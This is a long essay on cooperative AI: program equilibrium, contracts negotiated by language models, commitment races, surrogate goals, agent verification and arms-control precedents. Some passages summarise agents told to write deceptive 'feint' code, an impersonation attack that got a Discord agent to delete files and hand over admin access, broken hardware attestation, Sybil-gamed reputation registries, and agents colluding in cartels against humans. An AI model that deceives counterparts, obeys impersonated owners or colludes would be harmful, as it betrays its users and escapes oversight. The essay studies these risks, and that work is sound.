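In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a solution in which each player submits a program that receives the other player's code as input and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If Column submits anything else, Row's CliqueBot defects and Column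 gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

CliqueBot is brittle because a one-character difference between the two programs' code ends the cooperation. Critch and two colleagues studied a sturdier program, DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof within a set length limit that the other program will cooperate with it. If the limit is high enough, two DupocBots each find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other.

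These programs show that conditional commitments can make cooperation stable, but such commitments can make other outcomes stable too. In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a commitment folk theorem, which shows that in any two-player game, voluntary conditional commitments can sustain every feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself.

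In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. The theorem therefore covers the payoffs (3, 3), but also (1, 1) and the unequal (4.2, 1.2) and (1.2, 4.2). In the threat game, the target can guarantee itself only −2, by paying, so successful extortion is also a stable outcome. The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the players will reach.

Some equilibria will be easier to reach than others. Duclaux and colleagues built a library of eight programs for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 0. They found three groups of equilibria, one with full cooperation, one with partial cooperation and one with none. They simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread, and every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. This is encouraging, but the programs could only cooperate or defect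 outright, so none of them could make the 40 percent demand.

Reading code can also make new threats possible. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work on agents that can give up some payoff to simulate each other. Simulation leads to cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but in other games the new threats lower welfare.

### Does consent make the difference?

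The folk theorem makes Dafoe and colleagues' conjecture about multilateral commitment more precise. A driver in a game of Chicken can lock the steering wheel without the other driver's permission, but a contract needs both parties' signatures, so a party who would lose by signing can refuse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, therefore, no contract that both players knowingly sign can leave either with less than 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

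*CoopEval* cites a theoretical result with a similar implication. If players can each promise side payments on their own authority, they still won't cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so later designs required the players to accept a contract before it took effect. The benchmark's own theorem shows that contracts can stabilize any outcome that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. However, contracts don't remove the equilibrium in which everyone rejects the contract and defects.

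Requiring the target's consent to a contract does not protect it from a threat made before the signing. In the threat game, once the threatener has committed to punish refusal, the target will willingly sign a contract to hand over 2 points in return for being left alone. The contract even benefits both sides compared with what will happen if nobody signs. Whether multilateral commitment is benign therefore depends on the situation in which the parties negotiate, and an earlier unilateral commitment can make that situation coercive.

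Consent does not ensure a fair division of the gains either, since a party that would get 1 without a deal has reason to sign for 1.2. Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments that let agents trained by reinforcement learning agree on binding transfers of reward. The form of the contract was fixed, and the agents could bargain only over its terms. According to *CoopEval*, some contract designs of this kind can rule out wasteful outcomes but suffer from unequal ones.

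### Language models that sign contracts

Language models can write their own contracts. In *CoopEval*'s contract condition, each of the six models proposed payments that depended on the players' actions. The players voted on the proposals, and the winning one took effect only if they all accepted it. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 0.07 without any mechanism, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly and 0.80 with contracts.

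The models shared the gains unequally. Gemini 3 Flash, run without step-by-step reasoning, averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. In a simulation where users switched to better-performing models, the average under contracts rose to almost exactly 1, partly because the weaker negotiators became rarer. Real users with weak negotiators would bear the loss until they switched.

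*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) studies commitments that take time to fulfil. Two agents cross a small board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each starts with chips mostly of one colour, and they can promise to pay for each other's moves later. Without contracts, the agents broke an average of 32 percent of these promises, with Claude Haiku 4.5 breaking 1 percent and the smallest Qwen model 94 percent.

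The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before moving, and had another model turn the agreed terms into code that transferred the chips automatically. The players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. When the contract stayed in ordinary language and a judge model interpreted it at every move, agents often did worse than with no contract. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 79 percent of games with coded contracts, 61 percent with none and 46 percent with contracts in ordinary language. Agents seem to have relied too much on the vaguer, ordinary-language contracts and made too few of the further trades they needed.

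On boards where one player could reach the goal without help, the form of the contract affected who gained. Contracts about particular squares raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent and left the stronger player's about the same. Contracts about points were much more lopsided, and on 39 percent of boards only one player stood to receive any points from the other. Under these contracts, stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it demands came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

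In the experiment, each model played only against a copy of itself, mostly once per board, and the models are no longer the best available. But the experiment suggests that whoever designs a contract system can influence how equal the results are by limiting what the contracts may cover.

### Language models that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could use the transparency that program equilibrium requires. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, or 84 percent after they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

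An imperfect reader can still make cooperation the better choice. For example, suppose an agent cooperates only with programs it judges to be cooperative, and its judgement is right with probability *a*. With the earlier payoffs, a program that always cooperates earns 3*a* on average against this reader. One that always defects earns 5 when the reader misjudges it and 1 otherwise, which averages 5 − 4*a*. Cooperating earns more when *a* is above five-sevenths, or about 71 percent. At 88 percent, the cooperator earns 2.64 and the defector 1.48.

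The calculation assumes that nobody writes code to fool the reader. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write new programs over ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's previous program. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only this last group regularly wrote feints, meaning code designed mainly to mislead, but it did not do much better than its opponents.

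A simulation of which types of agent would spread had different results in different games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game about collecting coins, where each player can profit at the other's expense, the purely selfish type took over. The programs read their opponents' code much less after the first round, as the agents relied more on what they had learned in earlier rounds. The results are therefore better evidence about adaptation than about binding commitment.

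### The race to commit first

In the threat game, the side that commits first and makes sure the other knows has the advantage. An agent that waits to learn about its opponent may find that the opponent has already committed, and its best response is then to give way. It may therefore want to commit before it has learned or thought very much. Daniel Kokotajlo described this as the commitment races problem in a 2019 forum post. Hasty commitments are more likely to clash, and by the time the agents discover a clash, neither can back down.

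Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies the problem for artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's). In a research description for the MATS mentoring programme, also titled *Cooperative AI*, DiGiovanni worries that competing systems might make catastrophic, irreversible decisions under strategic pressure, such as which successors to hand control to.

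Jesse Clifton's 2019 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, takes seriously the possibility that even very intelligent agents will fail to see the danger and avoid it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* builds on that agenda. In its example, one AI system offers another a division of some territory, and they go to war if the offer is refused. The second system may be committed to rejecting unfair offers, which generally protects it from exploitation. Its developers might have built in this commitment, or it might have arisen in training that resembles evolution or imitates people. If the first system has a different idea of fairness, they fight, although both would have preferred some division to war.

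Better bargaining skills don't remove this problem, because there are several reasonable standards of fairness. One may recommend the largest total and another the most equal shares. The two systems could try to agree on a standard first, but each standard favours one of them, so choosing one is another bargaining problem. The article suggests that developers should coordinate early, before they know whom each standard would favour.

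An agent may also be unable to tell whether its opponent has made a commitment. Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* summarises an example of Clifton's in which one player proposes how to split 10 dollars and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Suppose a responder has rejected every offer below 4 dollars in many rounds. It may be building a reputation or have bound itself to refuse such offers. Both explanations fit the record equally well, however long it is. In a final, one-off game, a proposer who believes the first explanation offers 1 dollar. If the second is true, the responder refuses and both get nothing.

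As a remedy, Clifton proposes that agents talk before they bargain and agree on a shared model of the game, including what each side can do and what it wants. Each agent would have an incentive to misdescribe the game in its own favour, so each should also break off talks if the other's description differs too much from its own. That limits lying, but it could also exclude an honest agent with an unusual view of the situation. The remedy also doesn't help if the agents committed themselves before they started talking.

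The case for expecting commitment races rests on models and on analogies such as the Cuban missile crisis, so it's hard to say how likely they are. Early commitment can also be useful. In the Center on Long-Term Risk article's example, two friends want to attend a concert together but disagree on whether to hear Bach or Stravinsky. If one visibly commits to Bach, the other does best to come along. Committing first is dangerous mainly when the other side may have committed already, or when a clash would be far worse than a missed concert.

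### Making threats harmless

A target can respond to threats by committing never to give in, but in the threat game this leads to payoffs of −1, −5 if the threatener has also committed to carrying out the threat. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a less risky approach called a safe Pareto improvement. The parties change how their agents will behave in a way that leaves nobody worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. An agent that becomes more cooperative in the ordinary way may fear that others will exploit it. DiGiovanni explains that safe Pareto improvements avoid this problem because the agents' relative bargaining power stays the same.

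A surrogate goal is one way to do this. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend 100 dollars on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care exactly as much about Alice burning 100 dollars as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

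In the threat game, suppose the threatener can choose between the harmful threat and one that lowers its own payoff by 1 point and does no harm to the target's owner. The target's agent treats both alike, and the threatener uses the harmless one.

| What the target's agent does | Ordinary threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |
| Refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat | −1, −5 | −1, 0 |

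The threatener's payoffs are the same in both columns, so it has no reason to object. If half of all targets refuse, targets lose an average of 3.5 points per threat in the ordinary case and 1 point in the surrogate case.

Surrogate goals remove the damage from failed extortion, but they don't end extortion, since the owner still loses 2 points whenever the agent pays. Alice must also believe that the agent cares about burned money, which is an odd thing to care about. And if the agent treats both threats alike, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving her a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this could backfire against an Alice who ignores the surrogate goal or doesn't understand it.

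Harmless threats might also become more common. Someone who would hesitate to ruin a competitor, out of conscience or fear of the law, might be willing to threaten to burn their own money. Similarly, if a cheat's agent treats burned money as a punishment, the agent will behave as well as before when threatened, but the cheat is never hurt and so may be more willing to send out a dishonest agent. The table leaves out both effects because it assumes that a threat occurs.

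Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending 100 dollars on baking pineapple pizzas. Instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning it on examples worked much better, as did a three-step method. In that method, a model first decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat. If so, it translates the threat into the corresponding ordinary one. It then answers the translated version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals, because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be more inclined to refuse.

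A good implementation should not make the agent care about burning money for its own sake. In 1,216 other scenarios, where someone might burn money for reasons unrelated to threats, the three-step method changed the models' choices by 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The tests used older models such as GPT-4 and only let them give in or refuse. Real targets can also call the police or make counter-threats, and a real threat may harm a third person whom the harmless version leaves alone. It isn't obvious what the matching surrogate would be in such cases. DiGiovanni adds that the conditions under which agents would want to use safe Pareto improvements include assumptions about their beliefs that may not hold. An organisation of many people and AI assistants may also be less likely than a single agent to adopt them by default.

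### Which commitments pass

A general ability to make binding commitments fails the test of asymmetric benefit and does even worse on robustness to misuse. The device that lets Row commit to reciprocating also lets it commit to demanding 4.2 or to carrying out a threat, and a funder can't support one use without enabling the others. Unconditional commitments by one party look acceptable only where the parties mainly need to coordinate, as with a technical standard. In conflicts like Chicken, they mostly determine who has to give way.

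Commitments that need every party's consent do better, as Dafoe and colleagues guessed, but consent protects only the people who sign. Courts won't enforce a price-fixing contract between two shops, but a smart contract will carry it out unless someone has built in a way to stop it. The strongest candidate for support is therefore a contract system whose enforcer can refuse terms that harm outsiders or that one party accepted under threat. This ability to refuse is also the part companies are most likely to neglect, because much of its benefit goes to people outside the deal.

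Surrogate goals look good on all three criteria in theory. In the threat game they leave nobody worse off, and they give an extortionist no more than it could already get. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier experiments on them, so the area is neglected. The main doubts are whether other agents would believe in surrogate goals and whether using them would make threats more frequent. Disbelief is the less serious problem. If a threatener doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, it makes the ordinary threat, and the target is in the same position as it would be without a surrogate goal. By contrast, a target that has committed to refusing loses 5 if it isn't believed.

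## Verification and transparency between agents

If the target could prove its commitment, it would avoid that loss. Verification means checking a claim about an agent without trusting the agent. Dafoe and colleagues guessed that reputation systems and trusted hardware might favour honest revelation over deception. The usual argument is that a fact others can check is more useful to an honest party than to a liar.

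The earlier bargaining example shows why. The buyer valued the item at 10 and the list price was 8. The seller, whose cost was 6, prevented the trade by claiming a cost of 11. If buyers believe only receipts, that seller has no receipt for 11 and sells at 8. A seller whose cost was 9 would refuse 8, but can show the receipt and agree on 9.50, so that each side gains 0.50.

### Who operates the agent

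*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying agents to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. Someone first confirms who that is, then links that identity to a particular agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations, or a credential could prove only that some real person is responsible.

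It is less obvious what the credential should be attached to. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the trained model, the agent (a model with particular instructions and tools), the running process, and the authority that a person has delegated. Thousands of processes may run the same agent at once. A certificate for one process proves that the other party is running a trusted program, but not what that program will do next. An agent may also pass its authority to a helper, which then passes on part of it, and no deployed standard lets outsiders check a chain of several such steps.

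Agents also have to check credentials consistently. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an attack in which someone impersonated an agent's owner on Discord by changing their display name. In the channel where the agent knew the owner, it checked the account's ID number and detected the impersonation. In a new channel, it relied on the display name and accepted orders to shut down, delete files and hand over administrator access.

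A certificate that anyone can get without being properly checked may attract dishonest parties. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The advantage to honest parties therefore depends on how hard it is for dishonest ones to get the same certificate.

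### What the agent has done

Strangers can use a reputation record to learn how an agent has behaved. ERC-8004, launched on Ethereum in January 2026, is an open standard for keeping such records in registries on public blockchains, where anyone can list an agent and almost anyone can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses records collected from three blockchains up to 13 May, which included more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 percent of the ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

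The registry can report an average of an agent's ratings, and ratings have practically no upper or lower limit. To move the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *t*, an attacker needs one rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to 0. Capping ratings at 100 wouldn't help much, because one more top rating would lift the typical agent's average to 90. On Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the typical agent had received 70 cents in payments. The standard's designers warn users to average ratings only from reviewers they have reason to trust, but the expected systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet.

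People already seem to be gaming the registry. Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils, fake identities that one party uses to pass as many, by finding reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. This flagged 59 to 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 87 percent of the rated agents on the Base blockchain would have no ratings. Shared funding is only circumstantial evidence, but the repeated scores and templates also looked automated.

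Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence and giving more weight to ratings backed by evidence. Proof of payment would help less than it seems to, since an owner can pay its own agent from another account and lose only the fees. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting how much honest agents entrust to a group as a whole. If they entrust a total of 50 dollars to the group, for example, an attacker inside it can't take more than that, however many names it uses.

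Copying causes a deeper problem. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, because its partner remembers and defects in return. An agent that can come back under a new name gets 5 every time if others trust newcomers. If they don't, honest newcomers miss out on cooperation. An agent can also change while its record stays the same. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire its good record. The joint call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, seeks identity systems that still work when people copy, modify or merge agents, and excludes proposals that simply apply human reputation systems to AI.

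### What the agent is running

An agent may change its code after others have inspected it. Hardware attestation is meant to rule this out. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When software loads there, the hardware records a fingerprint of it and signs a report with a key derived from a secret in the chip. A remote party checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, then checks that the fingerprint matches the software it expects. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how attestation now extends to the graphics chips that run large models.

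Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, broke this protection with equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars, compared with an earlier estimate of around 170,000 dollars for such an attack. They built a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. These chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value, so they could compile a dictionary of encrypted values and use it to recover the key used to certify a fully updated Intel machine. With the key they could forge reports about software that had no protection, and they passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a different computer.

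Intel (2025) said the attack did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. That is reasonable if a data centre guards its machines, but an agent's counterparty may own the machine and so have the access and motive to attack it. Physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips using software alone.

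One response is to accept reports only from machines in known, guarded locations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations endorse the machines. This again requires some of the trust in an institution that attestation was meant to replace. The approach may be good enough for two companies whose agents both run at a large cloud provider with no stake in their deal, but it is much weaker between rival governments, neither of which would let the other's ally host its agent.

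### Whether it kept an agreement

Suppose a shopping agent promises a supplier not to pass the supplier's prices to a rival. The operator could show the supplier the agent's logs, but they also contain information about other people's business. A cryptographic proof can show that the agent kept its promise without revealing anything else. As it works, the agent publishes a sealed fingerprint of its records, so it can't rewrite them later. Afterwards it computes a proof that the records behind the fingerprint satisfy the agreed rule. The supplier can check the proof without seeing the records.

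The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) wants agents to be able to set up such checks themselves. Its research programme plan, *Scaling Trust* (2026), gives the example of a patient who lets a researcher verify something about a health record without handing the record over. Another example is "verifiable forgetting", in which a lender makes its decision and then proves that it has deleted the applicant's financial history.

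These proofs cover only the records, so an agent that passed on the prices through an unlogged channel could still prove that its log was clean. ARIA also considers advanced cryptography too expensive to be practical for many uses so far. It suggests secure hardware for low-stakes dealings, despite its weaker guarantees, and would keep cryptography for high-stakes cases that need little computation or can bear the expense. ERC-8004 also includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it by mid-May.

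### Why silence looks bad

When claims can be checked, people also learn something when an agent declines to make one. In 1981 the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each showed that this can lead everyone to reveal their private information, an effect known as unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) write in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that unravelling is often enough by itself to prevent the losses secrecy causes.

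In this invented example, five agents sell translations worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each agent knows the quality of its own work and can prove it at no cost. Without proof, buyers can't tell the agents apart, so they pay what they expect the work to be worth. If all five stay silent, each gets the average, 60. The best agent therefore proves its quality and gets 100. The remaining translations are worth 50 on average, so the agent whose work is worth 80 proves its quality too. The average then falls to 40, so the agent with work worth 60 does the same, and then to 30, so the agent with work worth 40 follows. Only the worst agent stays silent, and buyers can work out that its translation is worth 20.

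The process stops early if proof is expensive. If it costs 25, the best agent still gains by proving its quality, since it keeps 75 instead of 60. The agent worth 80 then keeps 55 by proving its quality instead of 50 by staying silent, but this is less than the 60 it got when all were silent. The agent worth 60 would keep only 35, so it stays silent and gets 40, as do the two worst agents. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that, when the costs are random, full unravelling fails a standard plausibility test whenever an outcome with partial disclosure also exists.

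Silence is also weaker evidence of low quality if some agents have no proof to offer. Suppose proof is free again but only half of the agents at each quality have it. Agents with proof reveal it if they are worth 60 or more, while those worth 20 or 40 stay silent, so buyers can't distinguish them from agents without proof. Buyers then pay about 51 for a silent agent. Better infrastructure would make hiding low quality harder by giving every agent a way to prove its quality.

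Buyers must also notice when a seller stays silent and draw the right conclusion. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) tested verifiable and unverifiable messages in a laboratory experiment and found that people broadly behaved as theory predicts, but not all did. Language models that believe a seller's false claims about costs may also fail to notice when the seller provides no receipt.

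### Disclosure with conditions

An agent may decline to prove a fact, even if doing so uses no resources, because the proof would also reveal something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war, and the same problem can arise in the earlier dispute over 100 points. Row offers Column 10 points because it thinks Column is probably weak. A tough Column fights instead, and on average Row gets 30 points and Column gets 40. Column could prove that it is tough by admitting Row's inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. If Row made a sneak attack on the weak point, Row would gain 10 points and Column would lose 25. If Row attacked the other place, Row would lose 15. Row therefore won't attack on a guess, but it would gain by attacking if it knew the weak point, so Column may refuse the inspection.

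| What a tough Column does | Row | Column | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses inspection, and they fight | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Allows inspection; Row offers 40 and attacks the weak point | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Allows inspection only if Row is bound not to attack and to split the gains | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Column would rather fight than accept an unconditional inspection, so it never reveals its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side submit a program that can examine the other's, as in program equilibrium, but that also controls what it discloses. If Row's program is bound to the agreed deal, Column's program reveals its secrets and carries out its own part. Otherwise, Column's program reveals nothing and punishes Row.

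They prove that such programs can sustain every feasible set of payoffs in which each player gets at least what the others could hold it down to without revealing their private information to it. This includes every such outcome that is efficient, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing. Earlier commitment devices could not verify private information, so they could only sustain outcomes in which no player would gain by lying about its own. In some bargaining problems, no efficient outcome meets that condition.

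The simplest version works only if everyone submits exactly the expected program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed another program that simulates the other players' programs and checks whether they disclose and cooperate. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each uses a shared random signal and, with a small probability, cooperates without checking. A player could exploit this by departing from the program, but if that probability is 1 percent, the gain is at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

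No current AI system can do all this. Sharing the program may reveal the secrets, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can read each other but report only the agreed results. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Independently trained neural networks may be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. The theorem also doesn't choose among outcomes, so it supports both the even split and one that leaves Column barely better off than fighting.

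### ARIA's programme

The Scaling Trust programme, with a budget of nearly 50 million pounds, funds tools, theory and a testing ground. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, Martin Kleppmann of Cambridge and Martin Pompéry of the SINE Foundation are building a Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure. A team led by Amanda Prorok, also at Cambridge, embeds watermarks in robots' movements to certify how they behave. Peter Gilbert's project at the RDI Foundation develops and measures agents' ability to audit cryptographic protocols, an ability that is also useful to attackers. Two theory teams are studying, among other things, whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself and whether models can learn to produce checkable proofs alongside their answers.

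The testing ground will be a physical space in the UK where agents run small businesses that trade, make payments and operate machines. Some teams will try to run successful businesses, and others will earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA plans to score agents on both how well they complete their tasks and how well they keep to their security rules, since an agent could stay secure by refusing every deal. The testing ground is due to open in early 2027. The best evidence so far comes from outsiders who examined or attacked systems already in use, and they found serious flaws in both the reputation registry and the hardware.

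ARIA argues that no single AI company could run a neutral testing ground like this. That seems right, and it makes the programme a stronger candidate for public funding than another identity protocol, since companies are already building those. A company also has little reason to publicise flaws in a standard its own products rely on.

### Proof in the wrong hands

Verification can make threats as credible as promises. In the threat game, better proof of commitment strengthens whichever side commits first. A public record of carrying out threats would likewise make an extortionist's future threats more credible.

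Colluding sellers also need to check on one another, since a high price is easier to sustain when each seller notices the others' price cuts. ARIA warns that teaching agents cryptography may let them, or malicious people, form cartels against humans. A supplier or customer who could inspect the sellers' messages would be better protected, but the tools that let an agent prove a single fact can also hide everything else from outsiders.

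Unravelling puts pressure on anyone who wants privacy. Once agents with nothing to hide publish their logs, refusing to do so looks suspicious, even when the aim is to protect a trade secret or a user's medical history. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records tied to agents' identities could help attackers pick out valuable targets, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

Verification often leaves the weaker party worse off. If tough Columns can prove that they are tough, a cautious Row no longer has to offer everyone 40. It can offer 10 to any Column without proof, so weak Columns get less even though they disclosed nothing. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) proves more generally that being able to disclose evidence can hurt the discloser when the other side would use full information to leave it with the bare minimum. Funders can reduce the harm by supporting proofs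 of narrow facts, such as that a buyer can pay the agreed price, over tools that reveal an agent's whole record. But a narrow proof does not protect someone whose counterparty can demand any proof it likes, so legal limits on those demands may matter as much as the technology.

These methods also cannot show what an agent is trying to achieve. Attestation can prove which model is running, but the same model can respond differently to the same input, and a certificate that promises good behaviour in general could create false confidence. The reasoning that models write out before they act gives some insight, but this may not last. A report by the UK AI Security Institute, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, examines how oversight could weaken as AI systems become more capable. For now, an agent that needs to rely on an unfamiliar agent's future behaviour is safer with a self-enforcing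 contract than with a certificate of good intentions.

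## Arms control verification as a precedent

No court can enforce a contract between rival governments, so their agreements usually last only as long as each side can tell whether the other is complying. If they can't tell, they may have to give up a deal that both want. One remedy is to fund better detection. The United States did this on a large scale while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, which is probably the best historical case of a government funding a technology because it would make an agreement possible.

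### Listening for explosions

In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. As alarm about fallout grew, both superpowers came to see a need to discuss a test ban, but they disagreed about whether the ban or monitoring should come first (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). The Soviet Union wanted testing to stop before anyone set up a monitoring system, and claimed that inspections without a treaty would help American spies. The United States wanted monitoring first because it feared that a closed society could test in secret.

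Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in July 1958 and agreed that existing methods could detect tests in the air and the sea. A deep underground test can be detected only by its seismic waves, and the experts had data from just one such explosion, of 1.7 kilotons. They accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the first wave moves the ground up at every distant station, while an earthquake moves it down at some of them. Western experts pointed out that a station's staff could reverse the reading by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

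The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of explosions of one kiloton or more would take about 650 posts. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170, which would identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator reported that, according to new tests, earthquakes that could be mistaken for an explosion of a given size were perhaps ten to fifteen times as common as the experts had thought.

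The Department of Defense responded in September 1959 with Project Vela, a research programme run by its Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA). Spending on the seismic part, Vela Uniform, rose from 10 million dollars in its first fiscal year to a rate of about 66 million the next, making it the country's largest earth science project, according to Bates's *Vela Uniform* (1961). By 1970 the government had spent 202 million dollars on seismology, not adjusted for inflation (National Research Council, *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring*, 1997).

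Part of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 120 seismograph stations with identical instruments, though the Soviet bloc, China and France hosted none. A single data centre sold copies of the stations' records to anyone at a nominal price, and the records helped scientists develop the theory of plate tectonics. According to DARPA's *Vela*, the agency also ran workshops and paid for research in other countries.

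### What the money bought

The research came too late for the first treaty. By 1963 Moscow would allow at most two or three inspections a year and Washington wanted more (Arms Control Association, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The experts had estimated 20 to 100 unidentified events a year, so three inspections would have covered 3 to 15 percent of them. The negotiators avoided the dispute by excluding underground tests, which removed the need for inspections (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). They then agreed in 12 days to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The first Vela satellites, built to detect explosions from orbit, were launched that October, after the signing.

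The partial ban changed where states tested more than whether they tested. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty did not seem to constrain the superpowers' weapons development.

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but a comprehensive treaty was still decades away. Negotiators in the 1970s settled for limits on the size of underground explosions, and neither superpower had ratified those treaties when Ringdal (1987) reviewed them. Between 1977 and 1980, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on arrangements for on-site inspections but suspended their talks without a treaty. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* argued that the means to police a full ban existed and that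 the remaining issues were political. States agreed on a comprehensive treaty in 1996, but the US Senate refused to ratify it.

Vela still does well on the criterion of neglect. When it began, only a few tens of institutions worldwide practised seismology, and no company had a reason to build a global network for detecting bombs. But the American military would probably have paid for some of this research even without the prospect of a treaty, because it also wanted to learn about foreign weapons. The programme solved the technical problem about five years after the negotiators needed the answer. In terms of the earlier formula for the value of support, Vela brought the technology forward by years, but the chance of adoption depended on politics it could not control.

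### Proving that a warhead is a warhead

A treaty that limits warheads rather than tests needs a way to check that the object in a crate is a warhead, although its owner will not let inspectors look inside. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *Nature*. Their protocol is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a version that uses radiographic film, and its main steps are these:

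1. The inspectors obtain a reference warhead that they have reason to think genuine, for example by picking one at random from a missile on duty.
2. In private, the owner exposes two films to the inverse of the image that the warhead would produce, and seals each film in a box.
3. The inspectors choose at random which box goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object they want to check.
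4. Radiation passes through both objects and adds their images to the films.
5. If the objects match, each image cancels the inverse and both films come out an even grey.

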